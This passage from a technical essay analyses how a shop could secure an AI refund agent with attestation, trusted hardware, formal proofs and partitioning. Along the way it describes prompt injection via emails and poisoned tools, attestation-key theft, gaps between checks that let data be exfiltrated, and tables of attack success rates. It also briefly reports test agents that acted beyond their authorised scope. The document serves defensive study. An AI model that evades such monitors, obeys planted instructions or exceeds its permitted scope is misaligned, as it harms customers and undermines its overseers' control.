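The design depends on keeping the root seed secret. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted it from EPYC Milan processors, the generation that introduced SEV-SNP, using only software. They assumed full control of the host and its stored firmware, which a cloud company has. The first step exploited a flaw that AMD had mentioned in a 2021 bulletin without technical detail. Since the root seed yields the seed for every firmware version, an attacker who has it can forge a report for any version, including those that fix the flaw. AMD acknowledged the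 first step, asked the researchers to wait until 12 May 2026 before publishing, and issued a security brief. A verifier who wants to rule out this attack would have to refuse all Milan machines, whatever firmware version they report.

Researchers obtained all these results on their own equipment, and a cloud company would risk its business by using them against customers. The results matter most to an owner who needs protection from a government order or a rogue administrator, since either could lead to an attack without the company as a whole deciding to cheat.

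### What a cloud customer can verify

Even with sound hardware, the shop needs to know which software the measurements correspond to. *SoK* (Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues, 2025) covers the confidential virtual machines of Microsoft Azure, Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud, which together had about 63% of the market. For each one, the researchers examined whether a customer could check every component while trusting only the chip maker.

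| Service | Can the customer reproduce the start-up measurement from source code? | Can the customer check the operating system? |
|---|---|---|
| Azure virtual machine (AMD) | No, the firmware is closed | Only by trusting Azure's firmware |
| Azure containers (AMD) | No, the base system is closed | No, though the customer can check the containers by trusting that base system |
| AWS virtual machine (AMD) | Yes, the firmware is open | No, the measurement leaves it out |
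| Google virtual machine (AMD) | No, the firmware is closed | No, the measurement leaves it out |
| Google virtual machine (Intel) | No, the firmware is closed | Only by trusting Google's firmware |

None of the five services passed. At AWS, a closed Amazon tool modifies the customer's system image before launch, and the customer can't retrieve the result. Even if the operating system were measured, there would therefore be no reference value to compare the measurement with. On Azure's virtual machines, Azure's software requests the hardware report at start-up and stores it, so a customer can't get a new one with their own nonce. None of the services lets a customer replace the virtual firmware, so the shop apparently couldn't install Omega's trusted monitor on any of them. Google also offers bare-metal machines on which customers can run their own software.

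Eisoldt and colleagues suggest several causes. Laws such as the US CLOUD Act can compel providers to hand over data, customers may lack the resources to maintain their own firmware, and many customers want protection mainly from one another. Banks that pool data to detect money laundering, for example, may treat the cloud company as neutral.

They conclude that these services are, strictly speaking, superfluous, because a confidential machine that requires trust in the provider has lost its purpose. That goes too far, since the shop is still better protected against other tenants and against an administrator who can reach the hypervisor but can't change the provider's firmware. Their test does show that a matching measurement on these services means the machine is running the firmware that Google or Azure published, and the shop learns little about what that firmware does.

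The study describes the services as they were in early 2025. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, Microsoft has since published the source code of the software layer that Azure places under each virtual machine, but offers no way to confirm that the running copy was built from it. Census Labs, a security company, tested Google machines with Intel processors and Nvidia H100 graphics processors. The main attestation steps worked as expected, but they depended on firmware that nobody outside the vendors can verify.

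### The subverted compiler

Publishing source code isn't enough to show that software can be trusted, as Unix co-creator Ken Thompson argued in his 1984 Turing Award lecture. A compiler translates source code into the machine code that a processor runs. Thompson imagined one that recognises the login program and adds a secret password while translating it. Anyone who read the compiler's source would notice, so he added a second change that makes the compiler recognise its own source and insert both changes. Once this compiler is built, its author can delete both changes from the source. The compiler will still produce corrupted compilers from the clean code, and someone who reads all the source of both programs will find nothing wrong.

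Sankar and colleagues proved that a gate written in 583 lines of Lean follows its rules. If the shop used this gate, a corrupted compiler could add a few instructions that approve every refund to one particular card, and the proof would still be correct. Attestation wouldn't detect the change, because the reference value would be a hash of the same compiler's output.

The best-known defence is a **reproducible build**. Developers remove everything that makes two builds of the same source code differ, such as timestamps, so that anyone can rebuild the program and compare hashes. The comparison reveals tampering by an intruder on the company's build server. Outsiders can check AWS's firmware this way, but Google's closed build tools prevent such a check. If everyone rebuilds with the same corrupted compiler, however, they all get the same corrupted program and the hashes match.

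David A. Wheeler's **diverse double-compiling** addresses that case by using a second compiler of unrelated origin. Let S be the source code of the suspect compiler A.

1. The unrelated compiler translates S into a program B. B and A contain different machine code, but if A is honest they do the same job, since both come from S.
2. B translates S into a program C.
3. If A is honest and the translation is reproducible, C is identical to A, byte for byte.

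Wheeler's method checks whether a compiler's executable matches its source code. It compiles that source with an unrelated compiler, uses the resulting compiler to compile the source again, and compares the output with the original executable. If the original contains hidden code of the kind Thompson described, which a compiler inserts into new copies of itself, and the unrelated compiler doesn't, the two executables will differ. To escape detection, an attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in the same way. Wheeler applied the method to GCC, one of the most widely used compilers. A match shows that the executable corresponds to its source, but somebody still has to read the source to check that it is safe.

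Compilers also have accidental bugs. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested C compilers with random programs and found errors in every one. In CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof that its output behaves like its input, they found errors only in the parts that the proof didn't cover.

Proof checkers can be much smaller than compilers. Lean accepts a proof only if its kernel, a program of a few thousand lines, can verify every step, and other programmers have written separate checkers for the same proofs. Soteria and VeriGuard use the verifiers Dafny and Nagini, which rely on a solver with several hundred thousand lines of code, so an error in the solver could let a false claim through. On this point, a Lean proof is the better choice for the shop's gate, but the gate still runs on an operating system far larger than the Honeywell system that Anderson considered too big to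 verify.

### Weighing the replies

One answer that defenders of attestation give to these attacks is to use hardware from several makers. The shop could run its gate on an Intel machine, an AMD machine and an Amazon machine, and the payment provider could refuse to pay unless all three agree. If each machine had an independent 5% chance of being compromised, the chance that all three were would be about 1 in 8,000. For R3, adding machines increases the risk, because each one holds the customer records and one leak is enough. The chance of at least one compromise rises from 5% to 14%. The assumption of independence is also optimistic, since TEE.fail works against both Intel and AMD, and three machines in the shop's back room all have the same owner.

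Location checks help show that a processor is in a known data centre, not somewhere an attacker could tamper with it in private. Intel has published a format in which a data centre's operator signs a statement that a particular processor is in its custody. The tools had not shipped when the Ritual engineer wrote, and AMD had announced no equivalent. Azure and Amazon's Nitro already provide such a signature. Google did not provide one for its ordinary confidential machines, so anyone could run its published firmware at home and produce a report that looked as if it came from Google. Flashbots, which builds infrastructure for the Ethereum blockchain, has designed a protocol that combines the chip maker's root of trust with the data centre's. Proof of Cloud sends people to confirm where a machine is, which will be hard to do for every processor.

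According to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*, researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying an attestation report to an encrypted web connection. In every one, an attacker could get a client to verify a legitimate server and then encrypt its data to a compromised machine. Putting a public key in the report is therefore a weaker protection than it seems once an attacker controls a single approved machine.

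Google would sign the location check, so it helps a customer who trusts Google but distrusts the shop, and doesn't help a shop that distrusts Google.

Revocation lets a maker withdraw a leaked key. After TEE.fail, the researchers ran a bot that issued false reports with a genuine Intel key, and Intel updated its revocation lists to limit the damage. The sample checking tool supplied with the bot still accepted the reports because it used a stored copy of the old list, so the customer's app would have to fetch the current list every time it checks a report. The harder problem is that a maker has to know a key has leaked before it can revoke it, and a shop that extracts its own key would not announce it as the researchers did.

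**Proofs without trusted hardware** remove the need to trust the processor's key. Flashbots names them as the long-term goal for BuilderNet, its network for assembling Ethereum blocks, and is meanwhile helping to design a system of location checks. The shop could use such proofs today for R1 and R2, because these rules need only a few equations, but proofs for the language model still take far too much computing. They also protect data less well than a TEE does, since the machine that produces the proof sees all of it. A zero-knowledge proof therefore hides the customer's records from the verifier but not from the cloud company. The proofs also rely on mathematical assumptions. A large quantum computer would break Groth16, along with the signatures that attestation reports use today.

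The engineer at Ritual expects that removing the need to trust an operator will require new hardware whose keys are destroyed by physical probing. Researchers are working on open designs of this kind, but the programme for the signing component alone will take four years.

Researchers could measure how far the shop can rely on current hardware. They would give independent teams three kinds of access to current machines: remote control of the hypervisor and firmware, an hour of physical access, and permanent ownership. The teams would record the money and time they needed to get a false report past a public verifier, then quietly keep using the stolen key to see how long it worked. If forging a report with remote access stayed expensive over several generations of processors, the shop could reasonably rely on attestation to protect it from its cloud company. The 2025 attacks have largely answered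 the question for permanent ownership, because about 1,000 dollars of equipment was enough and the makers do not intend to fix the flaw.

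## What each check still shows when one part is subverted

Someone who steals an attestation key can sign false reports, but the theft doesn't change the shop's gate or the proof that the gate keeps refunds within the limit. Other attacks get past the gate without affecting attestation. The shop can work out which evidence still holds after each attack by imagining each part of the refund agent subverted in turn.

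Suppose the shop uses all four kinds of evidence:

- Every hour, the server's hardware signs an attestation report covering the harness, the system prompt, the gate and the policy file. The model runs at an outside supplier.
- Before release, an engineer proved that the gate allows refunds only to the card that paid, and that it keeps each order's total within the limit in the policy file.
- Web Proofs show what the model supplier and the payment company replied, so a verifier can check the trace of each run.
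- Only the gate holds the payment credential, and it decides on every refund. It also checks the address on each email, but it can't judge whether the text describes another customer.

| Subverted part | Attestation | Static proof | Proof of the run | Action check | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An email contains a planted instruction | Passes | Holds | Valid, includes the email | Refuses forbidden refunds | R1 and R2 hold, R3 at risk |
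| An intruder edits the system prompt | Fails at the next check | Holds | Valid, includes the new prompt | Refuses forbidden refunds | R1 and R2 hold, R3 at risk |
| The payment function pays a different card | Passes | Holds for the call only | Valid, includes a false receipt | Allows the call | R1 fails, R2 and R3 at risk |
| The supplier swaps the model | Passes | Holds | Valid | Refuses forbidden refunds | R1 and R2 hold, R3 at risk |
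| Someone raises the limit in the policy file to 2,000 euros | Fails at the next check | Holds for the new limit | Valid | Allows refunds up to 2,000 | R2 fails |
| An administrator alters the running gate | Can pass | Holds for the approved code only | Valid, but leaves out the gate | Lost | All at risk |
| A thief has the attestation key | Passes for any software | Holds | Valid | Works | Hold, unless a forged report unlocks a secret |

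In the email row, R3 can fail even when all four kinds of evidence work correctly. The attacker may be a customer whose address the gate accepts, and the agent may describe someone else's purchases in its reply. The trace includes the planted text, so an auditor can find the cause, but only after the information has left the shop.

In the policy file row, the proof is still true but no longer useful. The engineer proved T(o) ≤ L(o), meaning that the total refunded on an order never exceeds its limit. That still holds after someone edits the limit to 2,000 euros, but the gate will now refund 1,500 euros without asking a manager. Attestation reveals the edit because the file's hash has changed, but if the person who edited the file also publishes the reference values, the new hash will match.

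When the payment function is subverted, the evidence consistently supports a false account of the payment. The gate compares the card in the call with the card that paid, and they match. The function then sends the money elsewhere and reports success, and the Web Proof confirms that the payment company sent that report. To detect this, the shop would need a source outside the system, such as a bank statement or a customer asking where the money is.

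A stolen attestation key does little harm to R1 and R2 if the shop installed the payment credential in the gate by hand. If a key broker instead releases the credential after checking an attestation report, the thief can forge a report, obtain the credential and make payments without the gate. Tying the credential to attestation protects the shop from an administrator who restarts the server with an altered gate, but the gate's protection then depends on the attestation key staying secret. The shop has to decide whether a stolen key or such an administrator is the greater threat.

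### An experiment that changed one part at a time

Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, tested several rows of this kind by simulating eight organisations modelled on universities, each with five agents for jobs such as admissions and financial aid. They added protections in stages. The system first required each request to carry a valid signature and a certificate from a recognised organisation. Next it also compared the agent's model, tools and system prompt with the approved versions. Finally it applied fixed rules to every database call.

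Most attacks were run 75 times, three times for each combination of five wordings and five language models. A panel of language models judged whether the system or the agent had stopped each attack.

| Attack | No protection | Signatures and certificates | Plus comparison with the approved version | Plus rules on each call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped model | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Edited system prompt | 27% | 27% | 100% | 100% |
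| Poisoned tool | 79% | 81% | 100% | 100% |
| Instruction planted in data | 51% | 52% | 52% | 52% |
| Order to change another organisation's records | 15% | 13% | 16% | 71% |
| Combining private data from two offices | 31% | 23% | 29% | 32% |

For the edited prompt, only the figures without protection and with the comparison come from tests. The other two were inferred from how the checks work.

The swapped model did its job normally, so only the comparison revealed the change. The protections made no measurable difference against planted instructions, and the result depended on the model. Two of the five models never resisted the attack, while another resisted it 93% of the time. The models were small or old, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, so newer ones may resist more often. Four of the five judges were also among the models under test, which is a weakness in the judging. Results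 for attacks that no protection targeted varied by 10 to 25 points between runs, so small differences in the table are not meaningful.

The 100% result for a poisoned tool offers the shop limited reassurance, because the system recognised the tool by its module and function name. A function that kept both names but did something different would apparently pass, and that is the change the shop has to fear from its payment company. A supplier that answered under the right model name with different weights would probably pass too. The comparison also relies on reports from the agent's own machine, and Nguyen and Husain acknowledge that someone who controls the machine can falsify them.

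### The gap between check and use

An attestation report describes the software at the moment of measurement, but the shop relies on it afterwards. If the shop checks its server at 10:00 and an administrator alters the running gate at 10:01, the shop won't find out before its next check at 11:00. Even that report may not show the change, because measured boot records programs as they load and the administrator may have changed the gate in memory. Bodea and colleagues also exclude this case from Omega's guarantees.

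More frequent checks shorten the delay before detection. The amount of data that can leave in that time is the sending speed multiplied by the delay. AEGIS, which compares an agent's actions with a profile of its job, collects evidence every second by default.

Suppose the shop has 40,000 customer records of 500 bytes each, or 20 megabytes, and a connection that carries 100 megabits (12.5 megabytes) per second. With checks one second apart, an intruder who starts just after a check can send 12.5 megabytes, or 25,000 records, before the next one. An intruder who starts at a random moment has half a second on average, enough to send 12,500 records. The table combines this example with the delays and overhead that Li and colleagues measured for AEGIS at three intervals.

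| Time between checks | Delay before detection | Verifier's share of a processor | Records sent during the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 0.05 seconds | 0.44% | about 1,250 |
| 1 second | 0.5 seconds | 0.04% | about 12,500 |
| 10 seconds | 5 seconds | 0.004% | all 40,000 |

The time it takes to stop the agent comes on top of these delays.

In the AEGIS tests, no attack sent more than 519 bytes, or about one record, before detection. The same attacks sent almost the same amounts when Li and colleagues replayed them in a controlled set-up, where the analysis took less than a thousandth of a second. The amounts were therefore probably small because the test attacks tried to send little, and a real intruder could try to send more.

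Limiting the agent's sending speed would help the shop more than checking more often. If the operating system limited the agent to 10 kilobytes per second, the agent could send at most 20 records between two checks one second apart. The checks would still be needed, because without them the whole customer list would be gone after about 33 minutes.

A speed limit does nothing for refunds, so the gate still has to decide before each payment.

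For the hourly attestation, the shop could use a payment credential that expires after five minutes and have the payment company renew it only after receiving a new report. An altered gate would then lose the credential within five minutes, if the alteration shows up in the report.

### Why trust does not pass along a chain

The refund agent may also depend on agents the shop doesn't run. Suppose a customer returns a kettle, and the refund agent (A) asks the parcel company's agent (B) whether it has arrived. B doesn't know, so it asks the warehouse's agent (C). A has verified B's attestation report, and B has verified C's. That doesn't establish that A can trust C, for several reasons:

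- The parcel company may accept software that the shop would reject.
- C may have changed since B checked it. If every agent checks its neighbour once an hour, A's evidence about B can be almost an hour old, and B's evidence about C may have been almost an hour old when A checked B. A then relies on evidence about C that is up to two hours old. With five links, it could be five hours old.
- B may have approved C for reporting where parcels are, whereas A wants to know whether the kettle is damaged.
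- B may mix C's answer with text from an unchecked source, and A can't separate the two.

A could rely on C if the evidence about B were much stronger. A would need to know that B's software refuses answers from unchecked agents, that B's list of approved software meets the shop's standards, that B checks C again for each request, and that B passes on C's signed answer unchanged. Software simple enough to verify could do all this, but B is an AI agent, and a planted instruction might cause it to summarise the answer wrongly. The parcel company would do better to use a small program like the shop's gate for this job.

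Forough and colleagues call this problem compound attestation and consider it one of the more basic open problems in protecting AI agents with hardware. Existing frameworks mainly let one verifier check one protected program. In their analysis, whether a user can trust C depends on what the reports claim, how the agents delegate work, and whether an agent in the middle has the authority to vouch for others. A full solution would be quick to verify and would combine evidence about which software ran, where each message came from, how recent the evidence is, which approvals have been withdrawn, and how much authority each agent received. They found no proposal that does all of this.

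Partial solutions exist. In Omega, messages between agents include a hash of the sender's full software configuration, so the receiver can check the sender before working with it. BlockA2A, which the survey by Forough and colleagues also covers, adds a blockchain record of what agents did. A could also send its own nonce to C and verify C's report directly, without relying on B's judgement. This works for a short chain whose members are known in advance, but the warehouse would have to answer requests from strangers and show them evidence about its software.

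The tools at the end of a chain are another weak point. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which lets a tool's server claim any permission without evidence. Forough and colleagues cite an analysis of 847 attack scenarios in which prompt injections succeeded 23 to 41% more often through MCP than through comparable connections without it. AttestMCP, an extension proposed in that analysis, makes servers prove what they are entitled to do.

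In Nguyen and Husain's simulation, the system verified the requester's certificate and the first agent's model, tools and prompt only once, when the request entered the group of organisations. When that agent passed the request to another organisation, the system checked only whether anyone had revoked that organisation. An edited prompt in the second or third agent would therefore have gone unnoticed, and the 100% in the table applies only to the first agent. Nguyen and Husain say that a real deployment should send the certificate with every hop and attest the receiving agent there. They have released a package that lets the receiving organisation require a signed report on the caller's software, but their results come from the simulation, not the package.

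The rules on database calls did apply along the whole chain. Under one of them, a request from one organisation can't change another's records, whichever agent makes the call. This raised the share of stopped attacks from 16% to 71%. The simulation could enforce the rule easily because a single program had access to every call and the origin of each request. Separate companies have no such program, so each request would have to carry signed evidence of its origin.

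The protections also can't stop a group of authorised agents from combining the information each is allowed to see. An attack that joined a student's financial and academic data looked like legitimate work involving two offices, so the system recorded it for later review and let it proceed. The record reveals edits and deletions in the middle, but not the removal of the latest entries, because nothing outside it shows how long it should be.

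### A red team inside an aircraft's computer

In three of the seven rows of the first table (the planted instruction, the edited system prompt and the swapped model), R1 and R2 hold only because the subverted agent can't tamper with the gate. The best evidence that this kind of separation can withstand skilled attackers comes from aircraft. DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, ran the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme to find out whether formally verified software could protect vehicles from hackers.

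*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes the trials. At the start, a red team of professional attackers got six weeks with the vehicles, their documentation and their source code. It found serious flaws in every vehicle and could take control of a small drone in flight. The researchers then rewrote much of the drone's software, and the red team couldn't break in during a second six-week attempt.

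The next trial is closer to the shop's problem, because the attackers started with control of part of the system. The researchers divided the drone's mission computer into two partitions. One contained the verified, security-critical software, including all communication with the ground. The other ran Linux, an ordinary operating system, with unverified camera software. A small verified kernel called seL4 kept the partitions apart. The red team received full administrator rights inside the Linux partition.

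After six weeks, the team had not broken out of its partition or disrupted the vehicle. In one test, it attacked from inside the partition during flight and destroyed the camera application, but all flight-critical functions kept working.

Boeing's engineers rebuilt the software of an autonomous helicopter, the Unmanned Little Bird, in the same way. According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, the red team had been able to crash the original version or divert it anywhere. In February 2017 the rebuilt helicopter flew with a safety pilot on board while malicious camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked its mission computer. The attacks compromised some subsystems, but the aircraft kept flying safely and the pilot never touched the controls.

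The researchers proved a good deal about the kernel and less about the aircraft as a whole:

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The kernel's 10,000 lines of C code do what their specification requires | Proved |
| No component ever gains more access than the access policy gives it | Proved |
| No component can change data that the policy puts out of its reach | Proved |
| No component can learn another's data without permission | Proved, except for what it can infer from timing |
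| The compiled kernel behaves like the C code | Proved for one type of processor |
| The start-up program sets up the partitions correctly | Proved for a precise model of the program, but not for its code |
| The aircraft as a whole is secure | Argued informally from the parts |
| The hardware is correct, and attackers can't physically reach it | Assumed |
| The encryption is sound, and nobody can guess the keys | Assumed |

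The proof of the kernel's correctness took about 11 person-years and some 480,000 lines, or 48 for each line of code. That much work is practical for a kernel that many systems can share, but not for every program on the machine. HACMS verified the isolation between the partitions and left the Linux side unverified.

Anderson's objection to hired intruders applies here too, since a team that finds nothing in six weeks may have missed something. But this test supplemented a proof, and its main use was to look for assumptions that the researchers had overlooked. The attackers also had the source code and a foothold inside, which real intruders rarely start with. Both accounts come from people who ran the programme or built its software, and neither trial included physical attacks like those on processors in 2025.

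The shop could copy this design by putting the refund agent in one partition and the gate in another, with a narrow channel between them for payment requests. The integrity proof would then mean that a hijacked agent can't change the gate's code, policy file or record of past refunds. The agent could still send false requests through the channel. The helicopter had the same problem. Its camera partition could do no worse than send incorrect data, but the software on the other side had to validate whatever it received. Whether R1 and R2 hold would depend on the gate's rules and on there being no other route to the payment function.

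In 2026, AI developers' own test agents acted beyond their authorised scope. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* identifies a missing action check in the Hugging Face attack, where nobody monitored what a shared service did on the agents' behalf.

Isolation does less for R3. The attack on the drone destroyed everything in its own partition, and the refund agent's partition contains customer data. The agent needs that data to answer complaints and also has to send messages, so a hijacked agent has both the records and a permitted way to send them out. The stricter rule that lets the agent open only the current customer's record would limit the loss, provided the shop also clears the partition between conversations. A hijacked agent could then reveal little that the customer didn't already know.

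*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* warns that the approach is less beneficial if the connections between components change while the system runs, or if security depends on too many large trusted components. A refund agent with a fixed set of three tools suits the approach well. An agent that installs new tools and starts other agents changes its own connections, so engineers would have to prove each new arrangement safe or limit the possible arrangements in advance.

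Collins Aerospace (2025) reported a first integration of seL4 in a presentation about its mission software for autonomous aircraft. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) describes a type of attack on drones that threatens both the HACMS approach and in-flight monitoring if an operator relies on monitoring alone.
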